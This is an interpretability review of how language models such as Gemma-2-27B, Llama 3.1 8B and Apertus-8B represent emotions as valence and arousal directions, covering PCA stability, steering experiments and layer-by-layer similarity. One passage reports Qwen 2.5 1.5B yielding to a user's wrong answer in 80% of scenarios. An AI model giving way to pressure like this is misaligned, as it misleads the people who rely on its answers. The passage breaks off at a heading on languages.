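Even that comparison is uncertain. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary more in some directions than in others. If differences between prompts were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the typical cosine between random directions would be 0.1, and −0.079 would be unremarkable. Shuffling the valence and arousal labels among the 120 prompts would give a suitable baseline.

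Camporese also plotted the prompts in the four quadrants of Russell's map, but the prompts' labels already combined positive or negative valence with high or low arousal. The probes are better evidence. They reached about 95% accuracy for valence and 98% to 99% for arousal, and this accuracy doesn't depend on the angle between the directions.

### Reading emotion vectors as words

Hollowell's work on Gemma shows how much a change of scale can matter in practice. To read an emotion vector v as words, one multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This put "guilt" first for "guilty" and gave "anxiety" and "nervousness" for "nervous".

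Gemma applies a final RMSNorm to an activation before doing this, and Hollowell tried the same step on the emotion vectors. Gemma stores each gain as a weight w and uses 1 + w, so the stored weights, which run from about −1.10 to 81.50, give gains from about −0.10 to 82.50. With the gains applied, "guilt" disappeared from the top five tokens for "guilty", and the list for "sad" filled with word fragments. The lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with unrelated fragments. "Angry" remained clear, and "calm" may have improved.

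A small component on a high-gain coordinate can cause this. The vector (1, 0.05) is 3° from the first axis. With gains of 1 and 82 it becomes (1, 4.1), which is 76° from that axis.

Hollowell's explanation is that a real activation has a large baseline that limits the effect of the gains, while a difference between averages has no such baseline. This can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by a different RMS multiplies every token's score by the same number and so can't change the tokens' order. The gains also multiply a small emotion vector when it is added to a real activation. Another possible reason is that the 14 layers after the one that supplied the vectors cancel or transform the high-gain components before the final normalisation.

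Hollowell concludes that the direct projection is right for comparing an emotion vector with word directions, and the normalised projection for reading real activations. It is easy to choose between them by accident, because the TransformerLens library by default folds the final gains into the unembedding matrix when it loads a model, so the same line of code can give either result. Hollowell turned this folding off.

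### What survives each transformation

A property depends on the particular coordinates if rotation changes it, and on the metric if rotation preserves it but a general linear map does not.

| Property of the emotion vectors | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single coordinate | can change | can change |
| Kurtosis | can change | can change |
| Lengths, distances and cosines | same | can change |
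| Nearest neighbours | same | can change |
| Variance shares and participation ratio | same | can change |
| A perfect circle | still a circle | generally an ellipse |
| Number of dimensions the vectors span | same | same |
| Whether a flat boundary can separate two emotions | same | same |
| Best fit of a weighted sum to human ratings | same | same |

The last row assumes a regression without a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression depends on the metric, because a change of scale can make its penalty heavier in some directions than in others.

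Of the quantities that depend on the metric, variance shares matter most for emotion geometry. In Gemma, the first principal component explains 26.7% of the variance among 171 emotion vectors. If the centred vectors span all 170 possible dimensions, some invertible linear map would give every dimension the same variance, so each component would explain about 0.6%. The vectors would contain the same information, and a weighted sum of their coordinates could match human valence ratings just as well. The claim that valence is the leading axis therefore depends on the usual metric, even though valence can be read from the vectors either way.

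## Whether valence and arousal are privileged axes

There is a good case that valence is a special axis among emotion vectors, at least under the usual metric, but the case for arousal is much weaker. The question here concerns only the plane in which researchers plot emotions, not the whole residual stream. Any point in that plane can be described by its valence and arousal or by its coordinates on axes rotated 45°, and psychologists argued for years about which pair of axes to use. In Gemma-2-27B, the leading principal components clearly aren't the 45° pair, but PCA barely separates arousal from a third component that nobody has named.

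### The rotation dispute in psychology

In 1985 the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a two-factor model of mood based on Russell's circle. They kept the plane but turned the axes by 45° and named them Positive Affect and Negative Affect. If V is valence and A is arousal, then

Positive Affect = (V + A) / √2

Negative Affect = (A − V) / √2

These are the excitement and distress axes from the table of Russell's words in the first section. The names are easy to misread, because Positive Affect means pleasant activation, not pleasantness. On Russell's map, for example, "calm" is pleasant but scores close to zero on Positive Affect.

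The misreading made the two models look more opposed than they are. Pleasure and displeasure are opposite points on the circle, even when the axes are Positive and Negative Affect. Those axes are perpendicular, so a person's score on one doesn't predict the score on the other. This sounds as if pleasant and unpleasant feelings were independent, which would contradict Russell.

According to *Chapter 5*, a psychology textbook chapter on dimensional models, Watson and Tellegen chose the new axes because they passed through the densest clusters of words. Factor analysts often find such axes with varimax, a rule that favours axes where each word scores high on one and near zero on the other. For words on a circle, it roughly maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the scores. A word halfway between two axes scores 0.71 on each, which gives a sum of 0.5. Turning the axes by 45° changes the scores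 to 1 and 0, and the sum to 1. Varimax therefore favours Watson and Tellegen's axes if a questionnaire has many words like "enthusiastic" and "distressed", and Russell's if it has many words like "pleased" and "sleepy". If the words are spread evenly, the average sum is 0.75 however the axes are turned, so varimax does not favour any pair of axes.

Later papers narrowed the disagreement. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999) defends the two-factor model as a robust description of self-rated mood but concedes that the circle doesn't fit the data closely. The dimensions aren't entirely independent, and only pleasantness is completely bipolar, meaning its two ends are true opposites. In a reply to Watson and Tellegen the same year, Russell and Carroll pointed out that both sides now accepted a bipolar dimension of valence. Rafaeli and Revelle describe a compromise suggested by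 authors from both sides, with two perpendicular dimensions and emotion words spread uniformly around a circle, which would make the choice of axes a matter of convenience.

The compromise is hard to reconcile with the finding about bipolarity. If valence is the only axis with true opposites at its ends, the circle isn't the same in every direction. Psychologists then have a reason to single out valence that doesn't depend on how many words lie near it, but they have no comparable reason to single out arousal.

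### Four grounds for calling an axis privileged

For a language model, four kinds of evidence could show that an axis is more than a convenient description:

- **Separated variance.** The emotion vectors spread out clearly more along the axis than along the directions perpendicular to it, or clearly less, so PCA has a reason to pick it.
- **Stability.** The axis stays in place when researchers repeat the analysis on a different sample of emotion words.
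- **Separable effects.** Steering along the axis changes one property of the model's text and leaves the other alone.
- **Use by later components.** The attention heads and neurons in later layers respond to the axis itself, and not equally to every mixture of it with another.

A high correlation with human ratings can help us name an axis, but it doesn't show that the axis is privileged in the model, so it isn't on the list. Ratings of emotion words for excitement and distress would also correlate with some directions in the plane.

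Hollowell didn't steer Gemma or study its later components, so those results cover only variance and stability. The evidence about steering comes from smaller models.

### Why Gemma's components are not a 45-degree blend

Suppose that human ratings of valence and arousal are uncorrelated, and that PC1 is the valence axis turned towards arousal by an angle θ. PC1 would then correlate with valence at cos θ and with arousal at sin θ. At 45° both correlations would be 0.71. The measured values at layer 31 are quite different:

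| | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 if it were a 45° blend | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PC1 in Gemma | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| PC2 if it were a 45° blend | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| PC2 in Gemma | −0.02 | 0.67 |

The values of 0.71 assume a perfect match between components and ratings. With a match as loose as Gemma's, a 45° blend would give correlations of about 0.5. The ratings cover only 45 words, so the 95% interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.41 to 0.17, and the interval around −0.02 extends about 0.3 either way. Both intervals exclude 0.5 and −0.5. Watson and Tellegen's axes are therefore not the leading components of Gemma's emotion vectors, although a rotation of 10° or 20° remains possible.

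Valence also passes the test of separated variance, because PC1 explains 13.4 percentage points more variance than PC2. This gap depends on the usual metric, as the previous section explained, but so does every other PCA result.

### A near-tie between the second and third components

Arousal does badly on the same test, because PC2 explains only 1.8 percentage points more of the variance than PC3. The emotion vectors are spread about 7% more widely along PC2 than along PC3.

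A nearly round cloud barely has a direction of greatest spread, so a small change in the data can turn the components a long way. Let λ₂ and λ₃ be the variances along PC2 and PC3. Suppose a change in the word list leaves those variances alone but makes the coordinates on the two components vary together, with covariance c. The new components are turned from the old ones by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₂ − λ₃)

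The gap between the variances is in the denominator, so the same disturbance has a much larger effect on a near-tie. If the words were a random sample of size n from a bell-shaped cloud, the typical covariance by chance would be

√(λ₂λ₃ / n)

Putting Gemma's shares into both formulas gives these typical rotations, by this author's arithmetic:

| Words in the list | Between PC1 and PC2 | Between PC2 and PC3 |
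|---|---|---|
| 171 | 6° | 24° |
| 45 | 11° | 32° |
| 27 | 14° | 35° |

The 171 words aren't a random sample of all emotion words, so the figures are only a guide. But they suggest that PC2 is loosely determined even on the full list. On short lists, PC2 and PC3 can also swap places. With 45 words, chance would typically shift PC2's variance by about 2.8 points, which is more than the gap between PC2 and PC3.

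A rotation between PC2 and PC3 moves arousal from one component to the other but keeps it in the plane they span. Hollowell's figures fit this account. PC2 alone correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.67, while the best weighted sum of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.75. Adding PC3 therefore raises the squared correlation from 0.45 to 0.56, whereas an unrelated component would typically raise it by only about 0.01. The best weighted sum correlates with PC2 at 0.67 / 0.75 = 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27°, close to the 24° that chance alone could produce with 171 words.

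Adding PC1 as well barely improves the fit, so the part of arousal that PC2 misses isn't in the valence component. Gemma's ambiguity therefore differs from the one in psychology, where Russell disagreed with Watson and Tellegen about how to rotate two axes within the plane of valence and arousal. In Gemma, the valence axis stays fixed while the arousal axis tilts out of the plane of PC1 and PC2 towards PC3.

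### The refit on 45 words

One can compare the components with 45 rated words either by computing the components from all 171 vectors and then looking up the scores of the 45, or by computing new components from the 45 vectors alone. Hollowell used the first method for the main results. With the second method, arousal no longer lines up with PC2.

The choice of method therefore determines whether the arousal result appears. Hollowell discloses that an earlier stage of the project used the refit before the full-list method replaced it. There is a good argument for the replacement, since the components can be estimated better from 171 words than from 45, and the correlation then describes the same components as the variance shares. Still, the 0.67 alone does not show how much it depends on this choice.

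The published interval for that correlation, 0.48 to 0.80, doesn't include this uncertainty, because Hollowell resampled the 45 rated words but kept the components from the full list. The correlations varied more in the refits on random sets of 27 words described earlier, where the median was 0.43 and the middle half ran from 0.19 to 0.65. So PC2 tracks arousal fairly well on some short lists and hardly at all on others, as one would expect from a near-tie.

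The source of the ratings matters less than the word list. Among all the components, PC2 matched arousal best in all three collections of human ratings that Hollowell tried (correlations of 0.67, 0.64 and 0.50). The 0.64 correlation comes from 161 words, so the result isn't limited to the 45 words.

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. To count, valence and arousal must each remain stable across word lists of different sizes and across different depths in the model. Arousal fails this test "narrowly", because it depends on the full word list and its sign relative to PC2 changes in earlier layers.

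This verdict seems right for the claim that arousal is the second principal component, but the test is stricter than necessary for the claim that Gemma represents arousal along a consistent direction. Because of the near-tie, PC2 would change between word lists even if the arousal direction stayed the same. A fairer test would fit one arousal direction to the ratings on half of the 161 words and another to the ratings on the other half, then measure the angle between them. A small angle would show that the direction is stable and that PCA describes it badly.

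### Steering at 12 angles

Variance and stability describe how the vectors are arranged, while steering tests whether the two axes have separate effects on a model's output. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered Llama 3.1 8B in 12 directions, 30° apart, within the plane it had fitted to the model's own ratings. It used 45 strengths and added the vector at every layer and token.

The 130 prompts avoided emotional language. Some described everyday events, such as a person opening a letter, while others asked the model to continue a story or answer a factual question. A separate language model, VAD-BERT, scored the valence and arousal of each response from 1 to 5. Without steering, the averages were 3.05 and 3.29, so there was room to move in both directions. At full strength, the four main directions had these effects:

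| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive valence (0°) | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| High arousal (90°) | no figure published | +0.50 |
| Negative valence (180°) | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Low arousal (270°) | no figure published | −0.16 |

Steering towards positive valence raised arousal as well as valence, and it raised arousal by almost as much as steering towards high arousal did. Steering towards high arousal apparently had little effect on valence, since the published plot shows valence changing mainly between the 0° and 180° sides.

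The researchers attribute the side effect to patterns in natural text, not to the geometry of the plane. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant passages tend to be more intense and eventful than neutral ones, so pushing the model towards either end of the valence axis makes its writing more arousing.

Splitting the side effect into two parts shows how much this could explain. The part that reverses with the steering direction is half the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering, (0.49 − 0.22) / 2 ≈ 0.14. The part that stays the same is their average, (0.49 + 0.22) / 2 ≈ 0.36. Most of the side effect is therefore a rise in arousal in both steering directions, as the researchers' explanation predicts. Misaligned axes can't produce this part, because an axis that pointed slightly towards high arousal at one end would point towards low arousal at the other.

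The smaller part, 0.14, could come from the axes. Llama's valence and arousal ratings for the 27 emotion words correlate at about 0.24, by my calculation, so the valence direction may include some arousal. If the researchers removed valence from the arousal axis to make the two perpendicular, arousal steering would have little effect on valence by construction, but valence steering could still affect arousal.

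The explanation from natural text is plausible but untested. VAD-BERT could have learned to score any strongly emotional text as arousing. The researchers had a second scorer for valence, which agreed with VAD-BERT, but they had none for arousal. One could test the explanation by scoring human-written passages with VAD-BERT and checking whether those 0.75 points more pleasant than neutral also score about 0.5 points higher on arousal.

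### Whether another pair of axes would do as well

Steering at intermediate angles produced graded blends of the two effects. This is good evidence that the plane controls the emotional tone of the text, but weak evidence that any particular axes within it are privileged. If steering in each direction moved the text equally far in the matching direction, any perpendicular pair of axes would look perfectly separable. Steering at 45° would raise excitement without changing distress, just as steering at 0° would raise valence without changing arousal.

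In Llama the effects weren't equal, so the pairs can be compared. This comparison uses only the parts of the effects that reverse with steering direction. It assumes that arousal steering doesn't change valence, and that effects at other angles are weighted sums of the effects along the valence and arousal axes. Steering along the valence axis changes valence by 0.74 and arousal by 0.14, while steering along the arousal axis changes arousal by 0.33. The unwanted effects for this pair total 0.14. For the 45° pair, steering towards excitement changes distress by −0.14, and steering towards distress changes excitement by −0.27. The sizes of these unwanted effects add up to 0.41. On these figures, valence and arousal are the more separable pair.

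But the comparison depends on treating one point of arousal as equal to one point of valence, which nothing in the experiment justifies. If arousal scores counted double, the unwanted effects would add up to 0.27 for either pair. The steering results therefore favour valence and arousal but are not conclusive. The scale used to score text raises the same problem that the previous section described for the metric of activation space.

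### The random controls

Steering along the two axes also changed other behaviour, such as how often the models refused requests. For those tests, the researchers compared the axes with nine random controls: three "in-plane", three perpendicular to the plane, and three completely random. They report that all nine had similarly flat effects. They published no such controls for the emotional tone of the text.

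The in-plane controls ought to be the most informative here, but the result is puzzling. Every direction in the plane is a mixture of the two axes:

direction = cos θ × valence + sin θ × arousal

Each control was a pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane, so it was the original pair rotated, perhaps with one direction reversed. At least one direction in each control pair must be within 45° of the arousal axis or its reverse, and so contain at least 71% of a full arousal step. If arousal steering has a strong effect, steering along that direction should have a visible one.

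The researchers don't define "in-plane", so more than one explanation is possible. They may have drawn directions from a larger space, such as the one spanned by the principal components, or drawn a new angle at every layer. Steering adds a vector at each of Llama's 32 layers, so new random angles would push towards high arousal at some layers and low arousal at others. By this report's calculation, the net push would typically be about an eighth as large as with a consistent direction, and its effect could easily look flat.

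Either way, the controls would not show that valence and arousal are special within their plane. Testing that claim would require applying the same rotation at every layer and reporting the results separately for each angle.

### Whether later components use the axes

The last ground is the most direct but has the thinnest evidence. To see how Llama's plane relates to the words the model produces, the same researchers projected onto it the unembedding vectors of words that often begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", and of words that often begin a compliant answer, such as "Here". The refusal words averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while the compliance words averaged about 0.012 and 0.

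These numbers are very small. If they are cosine similarities, they are smaller than 0.016, the typical size for a single pair of random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, although averaging over several words makes a chance result somewhat less likely. The direction of the difference matters for deciding which axis the model uses, but it is also unclear. The averages give an angle of 197°, close to the negative end of the valence axis, while the published angle is 256°, close to the low end of the arousal axis.

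The researchers also examined the 50 neurons in layers 16 to 31 that most promote refusal words and the 50 that most promote compliance words. The output directions of the refusal group leaned towards negative valence and low arousal, while those of the compliance group were near zero or positive. A neuron's output direction is what it adds to the residual stream, but whether the neuron uses an axis depends on its input weights, which determine what it responds to.

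A test with input weights would be fairly simple. For every neuron after the layer that supplies the emotion vectors, one could project the input weights onto the plane and record their angle θ, then average cos 4θ over the neurons that respond to the plane at all. An average near 1 would mean that neurons respond to valence or to arousal but rarely to both. An average near −1 would favour Watson and Tellegen's axes, and one near 0 would mean no preference between the two pairs. The main studies of emotion geometry haven't reported such a test.

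### The subspace and its names

These results support a stronger conclusion about the emotion subspace than about its axes. A model may well have a stable subspace in which emotions vary, while the axes researchers name within it depend partly on the word list and the ratings.

The choice of emotion words can rotate the principal components as well as change their variance. If eight emotions are spaced evenly around a circle in the valence–arousal plane, PCA has no preferred direction. Suppose we then add two synonyms for "excited" and two for "depressed", which lie at opposite ends of the 45° line, without changing the model. PC1 becomes Watson and Tellegen's Positive Affect, explains two-thirds of the variance, and correlates equally with valence and arousal, at 0.82. The clean separation in Gemma therefore partly reflects a list of 171 words that aren't concentrated along this diagonal.

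The choice of ratings matters more for arousal than for valence, as the earlier refit with human ratings suggested. Across 44,728 words, the three models' own ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.80 to 0.86 for valence but 0.44 to 0.55 for arousal.

One could use Hollowell's published vectors to test whether the subspace is stable even if its axes are not, by splitting the 171 words at random into two halves and computing the principal components of each. If only the subspace is stable, PC2 from one half will often point in a different direction from the other half's PC2, but will lie almost entirely within the plane spanned by the other half's PC2 and PC3. If it lies outside that plane, the subspace also depends on which words are on the list.

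## Whether the axes persist across layers and text corpora

The arrangement of emotion vectors changes little over much of a model's depth, and different models arrange the same emotions similarly. It is less clear whether valence keeps the same direction in activation space, because the usual similarity scores ignore rotation. One 2026 study reports that the valence direction shifts from layer to layer while the arrangement stays similar, but its method could produce that result even if the direction did not rotate.

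### Similarity scores and rotation

Sofroniew and colleagues compared layers using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each layer, they made a table of cosines between the vectors for 171 emotions, which covers 14,535 pairs. They then treated each table as a list of numbers and took the cosine between the lists.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, does nearly the same with dot products. Let X hold the emotion vectors at one layer, one per row, with the average row subtracted, and let Y hold those at another layer. The tables of dot products are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and

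CKA = (sum of K_ij L_ij) / √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

A CKA of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from overall size. Longer vectors have larger dot products, so they affect CKA more than RSA.

Because rotations preserve dot products and cosines, neither score changes if every vector turns together.

Suppose the toy model from the first section rotates by 90° between two layers, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Joy moves from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), where distress used to be. RSA and CKA between the two layers both equal 1, but the valence direction moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine between the old and new directions is zero. A distress probe fitted at the first layer would respond to joy at the second.

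Ignoring rotation is useful for comparing two models, because there is no reason to expect their coordinates to match. The layers of a single model, however, share a residual stream. A probe or steering vector from one layer should work at another only if its direction has at least partly persisted, and neither score can show that it has.

### Claude and Gemma layer by layer

Sofroniew and colleagues compared 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the arrangement of emotion representations was relatively stable through most of the model, particularly from the early-middle layers onwards.

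Emotion vectors can have the same arrangement in different layers and still carry different information. In one test, one prompt said that a marriage had been going "hard" lately and the other said "good", and both continued with the same text about an anniversary party. On that shared text, the emotion vectors' activations differed little between the prompts in early layers but still differed in late layers. Early layers seem to represent the emotion of the current words, and later layers the emotion of the whole situation.

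Hollowell compared all 46 layers of Gemma-2-27B with layer 31, the main analysis layer. The table gives averages for groups of layers, with a baseline in the first row. "Shared neighbours" is the Jaccard index between an emotion's five nearest neighbours at a given layer and its five nearest at layer 31. The arousal column uses absolute values.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Shared neighbours | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
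|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.882 | not given | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.56 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.59 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.77 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The arrangement reorganises at layers 22 to 26 and then barely changes until layer 40. A Jaccard index of 0.56 means that three or four of an emotion's five neighbours are typically the same as at layer 31, so even the early layers group similar emotions together.

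Arousal is less consistent across layers. With one sign convention for every layer, PC2's correlation with arousal was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, then stayed positive from layer 27. At layer 26, arousal lies mostly on PC3, and the best weighted sum of PC2 and PC3 correlates with it at 0.71, compared with 0.75 at layer 31. The two components together describe arousal almost equally well at both layers but divide it differently, so PC2's sign change doesn't mean that Gemma reverses arousal between layers 26 and 27.

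### The baseline from token embeddings

The first row of the table is for the vectors that Hollowell built from token embeddings alone. They reflect only the stories' vocabulary, yet their similarity to layer 31 is 0.882.

A score of 0.89 in the early layers is therefore much less impressive than it looks. By this measure, the first 22 layers hardly improve on the stories' vocabulary, and only the range from about 0.88 to 1 is informative. Using cosines to compare the tables doesn't explain the high starting point, because switching to Pearson correlation changed the layers' scores by at most 0.00004.

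Valence is also partly present in the embeddings, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation for arousal is only 0.18, from which Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct arousal in its layers. That conclusion may be too strong, because the 0.18 is for PC2 alone, and the layer 26 results show that PC2 can miss arousal that the next component carries. Predicting arousal from a weighted sum of several components of the embeddings, and testing the fit on held-out words, would show whether the embeddings lack this information or carry it in other components.

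### Whether the directions turn

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, but a direction found at one layer may not persist in later ones. The average length of Gemma's activations grows from about 3,300 at layer 12 to 19,400 at layer 31. If an emotion vector grew by the same factor, and everything added to it were perpendicular to the original, its cosine with the layer-12 vector would be 3,300 / 19,400 = 0.17. If later layers strengthened the existing direction, the cosine would stay near 1. RSA could be high in either case, provided the additions had the same arrangement as the original vectors.

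The unembedding matrix is a fixed reference because its word directions are the same for every layer. Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens by their score for each emotion vector and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word. The median rank number fell from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. So the vectors' relation to the output words changes sharply around the same layers where their arrangement reorganises.

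This suggests that the directions change, but it doesn't measure how far they turn. The rankings were computed with Gemma's final normalisation, which can magnify a small component on a high-gain coordinate. Hollowell also points out that all directions, not just those concerning emotion, might become easier to read as words at this depth.

Hollowell tried to find the layer at which each emotion vector stops changing direction. For 61% of emotions, a large change in the last few layers dominated the measurement, so the question remains open. The released data include the vectors at every layer, so anyone could compute the cosine between valence directions at, say, layers 27 and 34. That cosine can't be inferred from the similarity of 0.999 across that band.

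### Two small models and two sets of stories

Van der Ben and colleagues compared directions as well as arrangements. They studied Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and both models then processed both sets of stories. The table shows how strongly PC1 correlated with human valence ratings and PC2 with arousal ratings. Layer numbers are in brackets.

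| | Apertus-8B, Apertus stories | Apertus-8B, Gemma stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest valence | 0.72 (23) | 0.76 (31) | 0.79 (13) | 0.83 (16) |
| Valence at layer 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Valence at layer 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Valence at layer 24 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Highest arousal | 0.21 (1) | 0.45 (26) | 0.20 (40) | 0.43 (36) |

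PC1's correlation with valence peaks at a similar level in both models, but in late layers in Apertus and early layers in Gemma. In Apertus, PC1 is almost uncorrelated with valence until about layer 18 and tracks it well from layer 22. In Gemma, PC1 tracks valence up to layer 16 and stops at layer 17. Yet CKA between any two of Gemma's layers is at least 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the space is stable across layers even though the axis changes, and that Gemma keeps the valence information after the correlation collapses.

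In Apertus, the valence correlation on the Apertus stories is oddly constant in the early layers, staying between 0.0151 and 0.0154 at every layer from 2 to 8. PC1 must barely change across these layers, which suggests that something large enters the residual stream early and stays. One candidate is the extreme activation at the first token. The Claude recipe excludes that token, but van der Ben and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they included it, it would count for more in short stories, and PC1 could partly sort emotions by story length. Their cleaning step should remove much of this effect, so this is only a suspicion, but it would be easy to test by repeating the analysis without the first tokens.

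### Testing "stable space, unstable axis"

At least three things could make a valence direction look unstable: small samples, components that change places, and real rotation.

A change of places is enough to produce a collapse like Gemma's. Suppose that emotions vary along only two perpendicular axes, with a variance of 2 for valence and 1 for arousal, and that a later layer reverses the two variances. PC1 was valence and is now arousal, so its correlation with valence falls from 1 to 0 if the two are uncorrelated. Both directions are exactly where they were, and CKA is still

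(2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

In Gemma, the most likely explanation seems to be that another component overtook valence. The correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.14 in a single layer. Erasing valence that quickly would be harder, because the layer would have to write almost the exact opposite of what the residual stream already held. Arousal in the larger Gemma model behaved similarly, moving between PC2 and PC3 while staying in the plane they span.

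However, the high CKA is only weak evidence that valence information survives. Given the variance shares in Gemma-2-27B, CKA would still be about 0.73 if the variance along PC1 shrank to about a ninth of its size and everything else stayed the same.

Van der Ben and colleagues use PC1 as the valence direction wherever its correlation with valence ratings is statistically significant, and with this many words a correlation of about 0.15 is enough. At layer 24 of Gemma, on its own stories, the resulting direction accounts for about 3% of the variation in valence ratings. A low cosine between two such directions is weak evidence about how the model represents valence.

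Apertus is a harder case, because PC1 tracks valence well throughout its last ten layers. On the Apertus stories, the cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49, even though the arrangement was nearly constant over those layers by CKA. To turn a vector that far, a layer must add a vector at least 0.87 times as long. It would be surprising if one layer after another changed the valence direction that much. The result on the Gemma stories is equally strange. The valence directions agreed best at layers 2 to 11, where PC1 didn't track valence, and became noisy in later layers, where it did.

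Small samples don't easily explain this either. An average over nine stories is noisy, but every layer processes the same nine stories. If a story about grief happens to mention a boat, the residual stream carries information about the boat forward, so neighbouring layers should share the error. Small samples would cause larger differences between two sets of stories than between two neighbouring layers. An error in how the directions were computed is also possible.

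To separate the explanations, one could stop using PC1 and define valence by a fixed contrast: the average vector for a list of pleasant emotions minus the average for a list of unpleasant ones, with the same lists at every layer. This contrast can't switch to another component. The expected cosines would be:

| Explanation | Two halves of the stories, same layer | Same stories, neighbouring layers |
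|---|---|---|
| Small samples | low | high |
| Components change places | high | high |
| Real rotation | high | low |

If the last pattern appeared, one could fit a rotation between the two layers using activations from unrelated text and apply it to the first layer's valence direction. If the result matched the second layer's valence direction, that would show that the whole space had rotated. If it didn't, the model would have changed how it represents valence in particular. Van der Ben and colleagues also suggest testing whether a steering vector from one layer works at another.

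### How much the texts matter

In both models, the arousal correlations were about twice as high on Gemma's stories as on Apertus's. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and include more physical signs of arousal. The difference appears in both models, which is good evidence that it comes from the stories and not from a model's familiarity with its own writing.

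But each writer produced only one set of nine stories per emotion, so the difference could come from those particular stories and not from a lasting difference in style. The stories also differ in length, from 65 to 665 words for Apertus and from 81 to 298 for Gemma. The study checked only PC2, so some of the missing arousal may be on PC3. A new set of stories from each writer would show whether the gap is larger than the usual variation between sets.

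*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compared the effect of changing the source with the effect of changing the model. It used three sets of stories and four sets of images, for six emotions and three models. The medians were:

| What changed | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The stories or images | 0.90 | 0.66 |

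Most of the effect of source comes from RAF-DB, a collection of photographed faces in which disgust is closer to happiness and fear is closer to anger. Its median RSA with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the rest. Switching among the other sources therefore has less effect than the table suggests, though still more than switching models.

The same study found that the arrangement of emotions from one set of stories was stable across layers, with a similarity of at least 0.89 between any two layers. With only six emotions, though, unrelated arrangements would also score well above zero, because six centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −0.2 with one another. If the cosines vary around that average by about 0.2, the score would be about 0.5.

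To test whether Gemma's geometry reappears in text that Claude did not write, Hollowell correlated the projections for each pair of emotion vectors over 831,703 tokens of web text, books and chat logs. The correlations matched the cosines between the vectors at 0.907.

This result is less informative than it appears, because projections on two similar directions must rise and fall together. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two projections would equal the cosine between the two vectors, whatever the vectors meant. A fair control would be to repeat the test after turning all 171 vectors with the same random rotation, which keeps the cosines between them but removes their connection with emotion. If the match were much lower for the rotated vectors, that would show that the text itself reflects the emotions' arrangement.

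Extracting the vectors again from other texts gives stronger evidence. Reichman and colleagues did this and found close agreement between vectors from synthetic and human-written text. Hollowell also cites a 2026 study by Maheswaran and Desarkar, in which vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. Repeating Hollowell's analysis with stories from another writer would test whether this holds for all 171 emotions.

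### Directions in different models

Comparisons between models mostly concern how the emotions are arranged. Besides the agreement between model families described earlier, Jeong found that the arrangements in the base and chat-trained versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.985 in all five families with normal geometry. Chat training therefore seems to leave the arrangement largely intact.

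Two chat models can arrange emotions similarly and still behave differently. The correlation between the emotion arrangements of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B was 0.81, but when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen yielded in 80% of scenarios and Llama in 20%. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises after the emotion representation. That is plausible, but the models' emotion directions could also line up differently with the parts of the network that use them, and RSA can't distinguish between these explanations.

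In the vision-language study, vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. A rotation fitted to the vectors for five emotions was then used to predict the sixth. The prediction's cosine with the true vector averaged 0.31, while random vectors gave about zero.

They then fitted the rotation without using emotion vectors, by showing both models the same 3,000 ordinary photographs and matching the resulting activations. This raised the average cosine between matching emotions to 0.47. With neutral faces instead, it reached 0.70.

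Ministral's original vectors had essentially no selective effect when the researchers added them to Qwen3-VL's activations. After the rotation, they raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33 with the photographs and 4.11 with the neutral faces, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. The two models therefore arrange emotions in partly the same way but in different coordinates, and one model's vectors can steer the other only once the coordinates match. The same procedure would work between two layers of one model.

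Two vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects. Within each model, vectors from stories and from images had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 for the same emotion, but both kinds steered the model's reading of faces in similar ways. Later layers may use the part that the vectors share. A moderate rotation of the valence direction between layers might therefore affect steering less than the cosine suggests.

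### Directions in different languages

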